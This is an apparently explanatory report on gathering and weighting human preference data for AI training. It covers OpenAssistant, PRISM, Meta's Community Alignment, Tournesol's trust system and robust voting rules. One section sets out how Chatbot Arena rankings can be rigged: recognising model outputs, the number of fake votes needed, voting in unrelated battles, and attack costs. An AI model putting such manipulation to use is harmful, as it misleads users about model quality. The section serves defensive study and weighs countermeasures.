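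When tastes differ, the most precise weights are proportional to 1 / (0.04 + 0.20 / n), where n is the number of comparisons a person made. Someone who made 500 comparisons then gets about twice the weight of someone who made five, and even a million comparisons would never give more than twice. Someone who made one comparison gets a third of the weight of someone who made five, so exactly equal weights would be a mistake on a site where half the users take part only once. Equal weighting also depends on each account belonging to a different person, and Tournesol's trust scores address the risk that one person holds several accounts.

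Another remedy is to fit a separate model for each person, as Tournesol does. The busy person's 500 comparisons then mainly improve the estimate of that person's own preferences, which has an error of about 2 points. For someone with five comparisons, the error is about 20 points, so the estimate is too imprecise to use alone. A good model pulls such an estimate towards the group's average. With these numbers, someone who picked the warm response five times out of five gets an estimate of 80%, halfway between 100% and the average of 60%. If everyone will use the same chatbot, the developer still has to decide how to combine the individual models.

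### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant relied heavily on a few of its more than 13,500 volunteers. The project aimed to build an open alternative to ChatGPT and began collecting data in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. On 15 April, its founder announced the first release in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!* (Kilcher, 2023) and put the total at over 600,000 human-generated data points. About three-quarters of these were quality ratings and the rest were messages. Language models wrote another 8,576 messages.

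The project arranged its conversations as trees. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, such as "Why can't we divide by zero?" Others wrote competing replies as the assistant, and each reply could lead to a follow-up question and further replies. Writing, rating and ranking were separate tasks, so a tree could keep growing after a volunteer left. Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues published, each tree had a target of nine messages, and the system requested three reviews of each message and three rankings of competing replies.

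The project merged the rankings using a variant of Tideman's method (ranked pairs). Suppose nine people rank replies A, B and C. A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so the majorities form a cycle. The method accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts A over B and B over C, skips C over A, and produces the order A, B, C. Everyone who ranks a set of replies has equal influence on the merged ranking, but one person can rank replies to a great many prompts.

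Volunteers also preferred some tasks to others. Writing prompts was so popular that the project held a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Of the 66,497 trees in the first release, 52,159 were single prompts waiting in the lottery, and only 10,968 were complete.

The website awarded points and levels, and had daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Writing an assistant's reply earned more points than writing a prompt. Many of these points came later, if other volunteers ranked the reply highly and didn't mark it as spam. This gave people a reason to write well, but leaderboards also reward quantity, so they may have made the imbalance worse.

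The Trollboard, which counted negative labels, reports and down-votes, helped a small team of moderators decide whom to investigate. They could delete a single message or everything a person had written. A toxic-language detector gave deleted messages an average obscenity score of 2.0%, and kept messages 0.6%. Both scores are low, so moderators probably deleted many messages for other reasons, such as factual errors. People with unpopular opinions can also get down-votes, which is a good reason to have a human check the list before punishing anyone on it.

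Kilcher and colleagues chart how the work was distributed but don't state how much of it the busiest "power users" did. They warn that these people's values and interests are probably over-represented. Researchers can partly correct for this because each message in the final release includes its author's ID. But that release gives the ratings as averages and the rankings as a single merged order, so researchers can't use it to give the busiest raters less weight.

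The best evidence about who took part is a survey that the project advertised on Discord, a chat platform. About 2% of all volunteers, or 270 people, answered it. Among respondents, 89% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Over 95% were glad they had contributed, though 41% found the tasks repetitive. Active volunteers were more likely to see and answer the survey, so it represents everyone who signed up poorly, though it may better represent the people who supplied most of the data.

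English was the most common language in OpenAssistant's data because the project grew out of an English-speaking community of programmers, and Spanish came second because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning promoted the project. *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* describes the final release, whose completed trees contain 135,174 messages, 48% of them in English and 21% in Spanish. There are 295 messages in Esperanto, 80 in Arabic and none in Hindi.

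It is unclear how much the imbalance affected the judgements. The guidelines told volunteers to rank replies mainly on accuracy and helpfulness, and to set aside their personal beliefs. If they succeeded, their backgrounds would matter less. Kilcher and colleagues call for more research on this question. They acknowledge that their reward models learned from rankings of human-written replies, which may partly explain why reinforcement learning improved their models less consistently than it had improved InstructGPT. They recommend using their models only for academic research.

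The project ended the same year. Kilcher announced the closure in a video of 24 October, summarised on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2023). He said that other teams had used the data to train models, but that running the servers and moderation teams had become too much of a burden to justify. One user on the GitHub page of LAION, which hosted the project, said instead that many contributors had lost interest and left. The two explanations are compatible, and a project that relies on a few enthusiasts is especially vulnerable when they leave.

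### Groups that hardly take part

Equal weights and caps balance individuals, so they can't correct a pool in which nine out of ten people are men. One solution is a quota, which fixes in advance how many people to recruit from each group. Another is post-stratification, which adjusts the results afterwards by giving each person the weight

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the contributors

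Suppose 90 men and 10 women each make one comparison, and the target population is half women. If 60% of the men and 80% of the women pick the warm response, the unweighted result is 62%. To match the population, each man gets a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56, and each woman gets 50/10, or 5. The weighted result is 70%, which is what the target population would give if these contributors were typical of the men and women in it.

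This correction makes the result less precise, raising the standard error from 4.9 points to 6.8. Each woman now counts nine times as much as each man, so the effective number of contributors, calculated from shares of the total weight, falls from 100 to 36. If two of the women who chose the warm response had misclicked, correcting their answers would change the weighted result by 10 points but the unweighted one by only 2. A quota of 50 men and 50 women would give the same 70% with a standard error of 4.5 points, so it is usually better to recruit a representative sample than to reweight the answers afterwards.

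Xu and colleagues advise developers of preference datasets to define the target population, set quotas, recruit through several channels and record contributors' backgrounds so that the data can be weighted later. They cite an analysis which found that the developers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. Without this information, outsiders can't check for imbalance or correct it.

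Weighting can't help a group with no members in the database, because there are no judgements to weight. Empty groups become more likely when a developer considers several characteristics at once. For example, five countries, four age bands and two genders make 40 groups, so 100 contributors would average 2.5 per group, and some groups would probably be empty.

The people who take part may also differ from the rest of their group. If the ten women all came from a machine-learning forum, they might share the men's tastes, with only 60% picking the warm response. The weighted result would then be 60%, however many women elsewhere preferred warmth. Filling a quota from the same forum would have the same problem.

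Groups may also interpret the same question differently, which psychologists call measurement non-invariance. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that averages across groups can mislead when this happens. If "helpful" mostly means "informative" in one country and "emotionally supportive" in another, the developer needs to rewrite the question before deciding how to weight the groups.

PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published in 2024, was an important early attempt to recruit more widely. It contains 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people, 473 of whom belonged to United States and United Kingdom samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. PRISM recorded each person's choices separately and focused on topics where people's values differ. But the median contributor had only six conversations and made 19 comparisons, which is little data for a personal model. In addition,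 99% of comparisons were in English. Only one person judged each prompt, so when two contributors chose differently it was hard to tell whether they disagreed or had asked different questions. OpenAI's later CoVal project had several people judge each prompt.

### Views that nobody can choose

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One contributor would like a response that draws on religious faith, and another would prefer secular comfort. If all the available responses are secular, both contributors have to pick a secular one, and the database won't include this difference in their preferences.

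The Bradley–Terry model makes the difficulty precise. Let part of a response's score be w × f, where f is how religious the response is and w is how much the contributor values this. The gap between responses a and b then includes

w × (f_a − f_b)

If both responses are equally secular, this term is zero for every w, so the comparison provides no information about the contributor's religious preferences. Recruiting more religious contributors would not change that.

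Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Meta, investigated how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, such as a request for help talking to their mother, and chose among four responses. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the other three to include two opposite values and a balance between them.

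Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel found in surveys of values around the world. The first is between traditional and secular-rational values. The second is between survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, and self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy. For the first contrast, choosing the secular response scored 1, the balanced response 0.5 and the traditional response 0, and these scores were averaged for each person. The second contrast was scored in the same way, with 1 for the self-expression response.

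On these prompts, people's scores varied widely within every country but little between countries, so national quotas alone would miss much of the variation. The researchers then gave 21 language models the same questions in English. Almost all the models' scores leaned towards secular over traditional values and self-expression over survival values, and only 41% of people scored within the region that the models covered. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

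The 41% is the share of people whose scores on both contrasts were at least as high as the lowest model score, not the share of the models' answers that people would like. The main analysis left out every choice of the default Llama response, although such a choice suggests that the person was happy with a typical model answer. Some of the variation between people must also be due to chance. If the prompts were split about evenly, each person saw roughly seven for each contrast, and someone choosing randomly among the three selected responses would score below 0.35 or above 0.65 about a third of the time. The finding that models cluster together is much more reliable than the exact percentage.

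### Making the responses differ

Developers usually obtain several candidate responses by running a model repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of each token. Zhang and colleagues found that sets of four responses produced this way included a traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and a survival response 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls the amount of randomness, didn't consistently help, because different words can express the same values.

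Collecting more responses is a poor solution. If a model writes a traditional response 4% of the time, four independent responses have a 15% chance (1 − 0.96⁴) of including at least one. Raising that chance to 60% would take 23 responses, far more than people want to read.

Zhang and colleagues instead propose negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", so it can avoid repeating the responses it has already written. Of the sets produced this way, 60% included a traditional response and 53% included a survival response, although the instruction named neither value.

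They then tested whether this helps models learn. They took prompts from PRISM and compared responses from three sources: Llama 3.3 run repeatedly, PRISM's original 21 models, and Llama 3.3 with negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o acted as a contributor who always favoured one value, and they trained models on its choices. The table gives results for the larger of two Llama models after training with DPO. Each figure is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer closer to the chosen value than the original model's, so 50% means the model learned nothing.

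| Value to learn | One model, run repeatedly | 21 models | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Using 21 models barely helped because they tended to express the same values. Using one model with a better instruction helped much more. Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate this improvement when they describe it as holding across all the methods and values they tested. When they gave the smaller model ten examples in its prompt instead of training it, negatively correlated responses produced a 43% win rate for survival values, below the 49% from the 21 models' responses.

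GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a preference from these responses, not that people would like the resulting chatbot. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only two contrasts in values. A model asked for diverse values may also write caricatures. A religious contributor who has to choose between a secular response and a caricatured religious one may pick the secular one, and the database would then record the wrong preference.

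### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid contributors in the same five countries. In the first round of each conversation, three responses came from this method and the fourth was Llama's default. Contributors wrote the later prompts themselves. Meta told them to rely only on their own opinions, whereas OpenAssistant had told its volunteers to put theirs aside. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same responses.

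The work was spread fairly evenly. The median contributor completed 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons, close to the average of 65. The busiest person completed 249 conversations of at most four rounds each, and so made no more than 996 comparisons, or about 0.4% of the dataset. An employer can keep the work even by controlling how much it offers each person, which is much harder with volunteers.

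Recruiting a balanced group was harder, even at $28 to $90 an hour. Meta wanted contributors to match each country's generative AI users, a narrower target than the whole population. But 69% of the contributors in India were men, and only 4% were over 55. Older contributors struggled with the software, and some needed help over video calls. Meta ran a second recruitment round aimed at under-represented groups, then selected a subset of 2,215 people roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. This subset excludes the judgements of the other 1,388 people.

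Even the subset isn't balanced by education. In the full American group, 42% had at least some graduate education, while only 8% had gone no further than secondary school. Contributors also needed basic English, because the instructions were in English and the staff who checked their explanations had to be able to read them. The screening therefore excluded people who speak no English, even though two-thirds of the comparisons are in other languages.

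## Making sure each vote comes from one person

People can use fake accounts to get round quotas as well as caps, because they can register the accounts under any mix of ages and countries. Using many fake accounts to gain influence is called a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman with several personalities.

Suppose 100 people each make one comparison, and 60 pick the warm response while 40 pick the brisk one. Someone who wants brisk answers to win needs only 21 extra accounts to win 61 to 60. The effective number of contributors rises from 100 to 121, so the corrupted data looks better than the honest data on the usual measure of concentration.

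A better counting rule can't stop one person from outvoting others with extra accounts if it treats all accounts alike. The median, for example, ignores how extreme a score is, but someone with 101 accounts can outnumber 100 honest people and set it to any value. More generally, such a rule must give the same result for 100 honest people as for one person submitting the same judgements from 100 accounts, because the input is identical. A platform with open sign-up therefore needs evidence about who is behind each account, or a way to make extra accounts expensive.

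### How many votes it takes to move a ranking

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees responses from two randomly chosen models, votes for the better one and only then learns which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into Bradley–Terry scores and publishes a leaderboard. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, companies use these rankings to market their models, so they have a motive to cheat.

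Two studies from January 2025 estimated how much cheating it would take. Both used copies of the site's past votes, so neither affected the real leaderboard.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google, ETH Zurich and other institutions, found that software could recognise a chosen model's responses with more than 95% accuracy, so hiding the models' names offers little protection. The study estimated that changing the ranking would take roughly a thousand votes, though the number varied widely. Moving one of the top five models by a single place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model up to first took 3,127, while moving the last-placed model up four places took only 381, partly because low-ranked models had fewer genuine votes.

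These figures count only votes on battles where the attacker believed the chosen model was present. Most battles don't include that model, so the attacker has to go through many more battles than the figures count. Raising the second-placed model to first took 696 votes but about 45,000 interactions with the site.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can promote a model even by voting in battles that don't include it. Bradley–Terry fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models can change the position of a third. In a replay of about 1.7 million votes on 129 models, hundreds of new votes were enough to improve models' rankings. With 20,000 votes, this approach raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in battles that included the model.

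What Min and colleagues count as votes are closer to the first study's interactions, so the fair comparison is between their hundreds of votes and its tens of thousands of interactions, despite the similar headline figures. However, many of their tests used models ranked around 92nd, so they don't show that a few hundred votes could put a model in first place.

Rankings can be fragile even without fake votes. The Decoder describes a study by researchers at MIT and IBM in which removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model. This shows how small the lead at the top can be. It doesn't mean that two fake votes are enough to take first place, since the researchers searched the whole dataset for the votes that mattered most.

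### Defences for an open leaderboard

The first study gives a simple formula for what an attack costs:

cost = (accounts × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + one-off cost of learning to recognise the model

With no defences, one account is enough and each action is almost free, so the total is about $440, nearly all of it the one-off cost. Requiring a login raises the price of an account, and limiting votes per account raises the number of accounts needed. CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out bots, raise the price of each action.

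Refusing or discounting repeated prompts would raise the cost much more, by an estimated $2.20 per action. The 45,000 interactions needed to move the second-placed model to first would then cost about $99,000. This would deter a prankster, but perhaps not a company with a product to promote. A developer can also recognise its own model's responses far more easily than an outsider can, so this defence may be weakest against developers, who have the most to gain.

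Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users when the researchers reported the problem in August 2024. By the time the researchers published, the site was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots, and its operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the real leaderboard.

Platforms can also check for suspicious voting by comparing each user's votes with those of ordinary users. One such test flags anyone whose pattern would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. It would flag about 1,000 out of 100,000 honest users, including people with unusual tastes, and it can miss attackers who imitate ordinary users. In Min and colleagues' simulations, one kind of attacker reduced detection to 20% by behaving a little more like an ordinary user, while losing less than 15% of the improvement in rank.

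The first study proposes publishing slightly altered scores to catch attackers who copy the public ranking. Their votes then differ from those of real users, who judge the responses themselves. But the more the platform alters the scores, the less useful its leaderboard becomes.

Another defence discards new votes that contradict a confident prediction. When Min and colleagues threw out every vote for a model expected to lose at least 70% of the time, their attack still raised the chosen model by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the most lenient setting. The filter also distorts honest data. If one model beats another 75% of the time, about 25 of 100 honest votes should go to the weaker model. Discarding them makes the stronger model appear to win every time.

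These defences can make manipulation more expensive, but as the first study acknowledges, none of them can stop an attacker who pays real people to vote.

The website, now called Arena, still lets users submit as many votes as they like, and only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings, according to its *FAQ*. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. The ranking code and part of the data are public. Neither document mentions fake accounts or states that voters must log in. Arena may have undisclosed rate limits, and a platform has good reason to keep some of its defences secret, but outsiders can't assess how well secret defences work.

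Some changes listed in LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* should help. In July 2025, the site strengthened its systems for reducing the influence of repeated prompts and for spotting responses that reveal a model's identity. It had been turning 10% of ordinary chats into battles since March 2026, and in May it began counting the votes from them. The *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that this meaningfully increased the number of votes per day. More honest votes make each fake one less influential, but a newly listed model with little more than 1,000 votes would still be a much easier target than one with 50,000.

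### Bought and rented accounts

Paid platforms can check identities before anyone starts work, but the person who passes the check may not be the one making the judgements. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market on Facebook and WhatsApp in accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Prolific and Scale AI's Outlier.

Outlier pays people in Europe and the United States much more than people in Kenya, India or the Philippines for similar work. Someone in a low-paid country can therefore earn more by using a European's account, and the European can keep part of the pay without doing the work. One worker from Kenya said the Canadian owner of the account he used gave him half the earnings.

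A reporter posing as a Spanish resident called Bartolome met "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number and wanted to open an Outlier account using Bartolome's details. Felix claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day for work. The reporter stopped when Outlier's system required photo ID, so never tested whether the account would pass. The evidence that borrowed identities work comes from traders and workers, some of whom showed screenshots of accounts they had used. Traders have reasons to exaggerate. Another trader took $100 from Bartolome, delivered nothing and asked for $50 more.

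Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. The monitoring seems to catch some people, since a man who claimed to manage a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. But if he was telling the truth, identity verification had not stopped him from controlling those 40 accounts.

Someone who rents an account may still judge carefully, and one worker said that poor work gets accounts suspended. The harm to the records of who contributed is more certain. If a developer pays for Italian judgements and someone in Nairobi supplies them, the dataset misrepresents Italian preferences, and giving Italians more weight because they are underrepresented would multiply the error.

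### Ways to make extra votes expensive

Every remedy for fake accounts requires an attacker to obtain something harder to get than a new email address. The technical paper *Tournesol* reviews several of these remedies, and AlgorithmWatch's findings are relevant to another.

| Remedy | What an extra account requires | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | A deposit of money | Richer people can buy more influence |
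| Computing work | Hardware and electricity | It favours people with money or cheap resources |
| Identity documents | A real person's documents | People lend or sell their identities |
| Proof of personhood | A credential that each person can get only once | It is very hard to organise on a large scale |
| Trusted email domain | An address from an organisation that knows its members | Most people don't have one |
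| Vouching | A trusted person's word | Newcomers need the right acquaintances, and vouchers can lie or make mistakes |

Stake and computing work, both familiar from cryptocurrencies, suit systems in which influence should follow investment, but they are a poor fit for deciding which videos deserve an audience. If each account costs $1 of electricity, the 21 fake accounts in the earlier example cost $21. Raising the cost to $1,000 per account would stop most pranksters and nearly all volunteers, but a government or large company could still pay.

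Proof of personhood comes closest to one person, one vote. In one proposal, everyone attends events held at the same time, since nobody can be in two places at once. This could work for a town but would be difficult for an international website. It also wouldn't prevent account renting, because people can sell the use of a genuine credential.

Checking identity documents is practical for an employer, which has to know whom it is paying anyway. A volunteer project would have to collect sensitive records from people who only want to compare a few videos, and some of them would leave. Requiring a phone number or social media login is a milder check that takes honest users little effort, because they usually have one already. However, the Chatbot Arena researchers warn that people may behave differently once they no longer feel anonymous.

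Tournesol combines trusted email domains with vouching. The project trusts addresses from organisations such as the Swiss university EPFL and the World Health Organization, which give addresses only to people they know. It doesn't trust Gmail or Proton Mail addresses, because anyone can create many of them. People without a trusted address can gain trust if other contributors vouch that they are human and use only one active Tournesol account.

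### How Tournesol spreads trust

Tournesol's method, LipschiTrust, adapts an older one called EigenTrust. In EigenTrust, an imaginary walker starts at a random trusted person, follows vouches from one person to the next, and occasionally jumps back to the start. A person's trust is the share of time the walker spends with them. Unlike EigenTrust, LipschiTrust guarantees a limit on how much one person can affect everyone else's trust.

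The calculation works as follows:

1. Give each contributor with a confirmed address at a trusted domain a starting trust of 0.8, and everyone else 0.
2. If a contributor vouches for k people, give each of those vouches a weight of 1 / (k + 5). The 5 represents an imaginary account, the sink, which counts as five people and absorbs their share of the trust.
3. Let each vouch pass on the voucher's trust × the weight × 0.8. The final 0.8 is a decay, which makes trust weaken at every step.
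4. Add what each contributor receives to their starting trust, and reduce any total above 1 to exactly 1. This is called clipping.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new totals until they settle.

The final scores satisfy

trust = the smaller of 1 and [starting trust + 0.8 × sum over vouchers of (voucher's trust × weight)]

Suppose Nadia has a university address and a trust of 0.8. She vouches for Omar, who uses Gmail, and for nobody else. Her vouch has a weight of 1/6, so Omar gets

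0.8 × 0.8 × 1/6 = 0.107

If Omar then vouches for one friend, the friend gets only 0.014. Omar would need ten vouches like Nadia's to reach full trust, because nine would take him to only 0.96.

The sink makes each vouch worth less, but it also makes people less reluctant to vouch. Without it, Nadia's only vouch would give Omar 0.64 trust, and vouching for a second person would cut his trust to 0.32. With the sink, a second vouch lowers Omar's trust only from 0.107 to 0.091.

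The repeated calculation always settles on the same scores. Each round shrinks the remaining error by at least a fifth, so with 7,000 accounts, 123 rounds bring the total error below one hundred-millionth. A contributor gets trust only if a chain of vouches leads to them from somebody with a trusted address. A thousand fake accounts that vouch for one another therefore get no trust unless someone outside the group vouches for one of them.

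### What one dishonest voucher can do

The main theorem in *Tournesol* limits the damage when this happens. Compare everyone's trust with what it would be if one contributor had vouched for nobody. Added up over all accounts, the difference is at most

0.8 / (1 − 0.8) × that contributor's trust = 4 × that contributor's trust

where the contributor's trust is the amount they would have without their own vouches. No one's trust can exceed 1, so one person's vouches can move at most 4 units in total.

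The 4 comes from adding up the most that can be passed on at each step in a chain. A fully trusted person can pass on at most 0.8 units directly. The people who receive them can pass on at most 0.8 of that, or 0.64, and the next group at most 0.512. These amounts add up to 4 if the chain continues forever, and clipping can only reduce this total.

The limit is the same whether the dishonest person vouches for ten fake accounts or ten thousand, as a defence against Sybil attacks requires. Ordinary vouching stays well below the limit. If everyone in the chain vouched for five new people, the sink would absorb half the trust at each step, and the total would be about 0.67 units. Someone with many fake accounts could get much closer to the theorem's limit of 4 units, so it is safer to plan for that figure.

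Four units is still a lot. A fully trusted person could control up to five units, including their own, which is as much as five honest people with full trust. Several people who vouch dishonestly could control several times as much.

The theorem also covers only vouches, so it doesn't limit how much trust can enter through email addresses. If a trusted organisation, or a hacker who controlled its email system, created 1,000 addresses, the accounts opened with them would start with 800 units in total. A person with addresses at two universities could open two accounts with 0.8 units each. The system therefore relies on the trusted organisations continuing to give each person only one address.

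### From trust to voting rights

Tournesol gives everyone a voting right, which is the weight of one contributor's judgement of one item, because most newcomers would have no influence if it used trust directly as the weight. It limits how much weight it gives without evidence of trust.

For each video, Tournesol first adds up the trust of everyone who has compared it. (Judgements that contributors keep private count for half.) The extra weight that it can hand out is at most

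2 + 0.1 × trusted total

Tournesol then sets a minimum voting right for that video. Anyone whose trust is below the minimum gets the minimum, and everyone else gets a voting right equal to their trust. The minimum is as high as the permitted extra voting rights allow, but never above 1.

Suppose ten people with full trust have compared a video. Their trust adds up to 10, so Tournesol can give away 3 units of voting weight. If two strangers with no trust also compare the video, each gets a full voting right of 1, which uses only 2 units. If 100 fake accounts compare it instead, they share the 3 units and get 0.03 each. A thousand would get 0.003 each. In both cases, the attacker's total weight is 3, or 23% of the overall total of 13.

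The protection is much weaker for videos that few trusted people have compared.

| Trusted total | Most extra weight | Largest share for accounts with no trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 52% |
| 10 | 3 | 23% |
| 100 | 12 | 11% |

Fake accounts can outweigh trusted contributors whenever the trusted total is below about 2.2, which is less than the combined weight of three people with university addresses. Tournesol's data is so sparse that this must be true of many videos. It would therefore be easier for an attacker to promote an obscure video than to discredit a popular one. How far fake accounts can move a video's score also depends on the rule that combines the weighted scores, which Tournesol designed to limit the effect of each unit of weight.

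The fixed 2 units are meant to favour newcomers. Without them, a stranger who was the first to compare a video would have no vote on it. Lowering the figure would make obscure videos safer but leave more of them without a usable score.

### People without a trusted address

Honest strangers share the same allowance as fake accounts. Suppose ten honest people with no trust have joined the ten trusted ones, and each stranger has a voting right of 0.3. If 100 fake accounts then compare the video, all 110 share the 3 units. Each honest stranger's voting right falls by more than 90%, to 0.027, while those of the trusted contributors barely change.

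A single vouch gives some protection against this. Omar's trust of 0.107 is small, but he keeps all of it however many fake accounts appear, and it is more than three times what each of the 100 fake accounts gets. But he has it only because he knows Nadia. People who work or study at a university or an international organisation get 0.8 without knowing anyone else on Tournesol. Someone who drives a lorry, has retired or lives in a country whose universities aren't on the list has to find people to vouch for them, which may be hard because people mostly know others like themselves.

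Vouching probably strengthens the imbalance that self-selection already causes, and reweighting can't help groups with no trusted members. Vouching events at libraries or community centres might help these groups, though someone could also use any of these events to deceive the vouchers.

Tournesol's managers decide by hand which email domains to trust, and this gives them a lot of power. If they add a university where 50 active contributors have accounts, those contributors gain up to 40 units of trust between them, ten times the most that one person's vouches can move. Removing the university would take away that starting trust and lower the trust of everyone who relied on those contributors' vouches.

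The managers publish the list, so outsiders can see which organisations are on it and object. According to the technical paper, the project still needs a secure way for contributors to govern the list together. This is difficult because a vote on which domains to trust would require voting rights, which Tournesol currently derives from the list.

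## Limiting what one contributor can change

A voting right sets how much weight a contributor's judgement carries, but the rule that combines the judgements determines how far that weight can move a score. Under a simple average, one person with an ordinary voting right can move a score as far as they like. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) introduced a rule that prevents this, and Tournesol uses an adapted version.

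Tournesol uses each contributor's comparisons to calculate their scores for the items they have judged, and the rule starts from these scores. Everyone in the examples has a voting right of 1 unless stated otherwise.

### A limit that needs no honest majority

A rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if removing one contributor's judgements never changes any item's score by more than L, whatever anyone reported. If L is 0.1, one hostile contributor can move a score by at most 0.1, and five working together can move it by at most 0.5. With unequal voting rights, the limit is L times the voting right, so an account with a voting right of 0.03 can move a score by at most 0.003.

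Classical robust statistics usually guarantees instead that the result stays close to the honest answer, however extreme the false data, as long as most contributors are honest. This is better protection where the condition holds, but in sparse data the condition often fails for individual items. Suppose 990 of 1,000 contributors are honest, and each of them judges 20 of 35,000 videos. They produce 19,800 judgements, so at least 15,200 videos have no honest judgement, and a single hostile contributor would be the majority on any of those.

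Lipschitz resilience limits the damage on such videos but does not guarantee a correct score. A rule that scored every video zero would satisfy it, so a useful rule must also produce correct scores when contributors are honest.

The mean does not limit how far one contributor can move the result. If ten people give the nutrition lecture a score of 2, an eleventh can lower the average to −5 by reporting −75. The median is not affected by how extreme that score is, but it fails when the hostile contributor is the only one giving a score. As Hoang (2023) points out in *Secure statistics for collaborative algorithmic governance*, the median of a single score is that score.

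The median can also fail when many people have rated an item. If 1,000 people give a video 0 and 1,000 give it 5, one more person can decide whether the median is 0 or 5. The gap between the two groups' scores could be any size, so no value of L covers every case.

### The regularised median

The quadratically regularised median is the number z that minimises

z² / (2L) + sum of |z − θ_n|

where θ_n is contributor n's score for the item. The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term penalises distance from zero.

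The formula works like a tug-of-war. Each contributor pulls z towards their own score with a force of 1, however far away that score is. A spring pulls z back towards zero with a force of z / L, and z settles where the forces balance. The proof that one contributor can move z by at most L takes four steps:

1. Before anyone leaves, the forces on z add up to zero.
2. Removing one contributor takes away a pull of at most 1, which leaves an imbalance of at most 1.
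3. As z moves, the spring's resistance grows by 1 for every distance L. Other contributors can only add to this resistance, because anyone whose score z passes starts to pull it back.
4. The forces therefore balance again by the time z has moved a distance L.

With L at 0.1, the spring pulls with a force of 10z, so a lone contributor who reports 1,000, or even a million, can move the score only to 0.1. The same limit applies to honest contributors. If three people all give the lecture a 2, its score rises only to 0.3, and it takes 20 of them to bring it to 2.

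| Reported scores | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person: 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Three people: 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Twenty people: 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Thirty people: 2; one person: −1,000 | −30.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Thirty people: 2; fifteen people: −1,000 | −332 | 2 | 1.5 |

This protection also limits honest contributors, because the rule treats three enthusiasts the same way as three accomplices. A superb lecture that three people score at 2 gets 0.3, while a passable video that five people score at 0.5 gets the full 0.5 and ranks higher. The last row shows another drawback. When two-thirds of the scores were honest, the attackers would have had no effect on the ordinary median.

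With a larger L, fewer honest people are needed to move a score, but each hostile person can also move it further. When L is 1, two honest people are enough to bring a score to 2, but one hostile person can move a score by a whole point. L also limits the influence of honest people who exaggerate, although it doesn't remove their reason to do so.

### When people use different scales

Honest people can have the same preferences and still report different scores. Hoang describes some reviewers as addicted to complaining and others as addicted to exaggeration. Allouah and colleagues treat two people's preferences as the same if multiplying one person's scores by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other's, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

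If everybody judged everything, such differences would matter less, because each item would get the same mixture of harsh and generous reviewers. With sparse data, one item may get only the harsh ones. Allouah and colleagues therefore ask for sparse unanimity, which means that the rule recovers preferences that everyone shares, up to a choice of scale, under three conditions:

- Each contributor's scores match the shared preferences, on that person's own scale, for the items they judged.
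- Any two contributors have judged at least one pair of items in common, and each of them gave the two items different scores.
- Enough people have scored every item. The number needed may depend on the shared preferences but not on who judged which items.

Their example has four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and two groups of equal size. The first group judges items 1 to 3 and subtracts 1 from every true score. The second judges items 2 to 4, doubles the true scores and adds 2.

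| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Ratio of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 : 2 : 1 |
| First group | −3 | −2 | 0 | – | |
| Second group | – | 0 | 4 | 6 | |
| Plain average | −3 | −1 | 2 | 6 | 2 : 3 : 4 |
| Average after normalising each group | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 : 4 : 1 |

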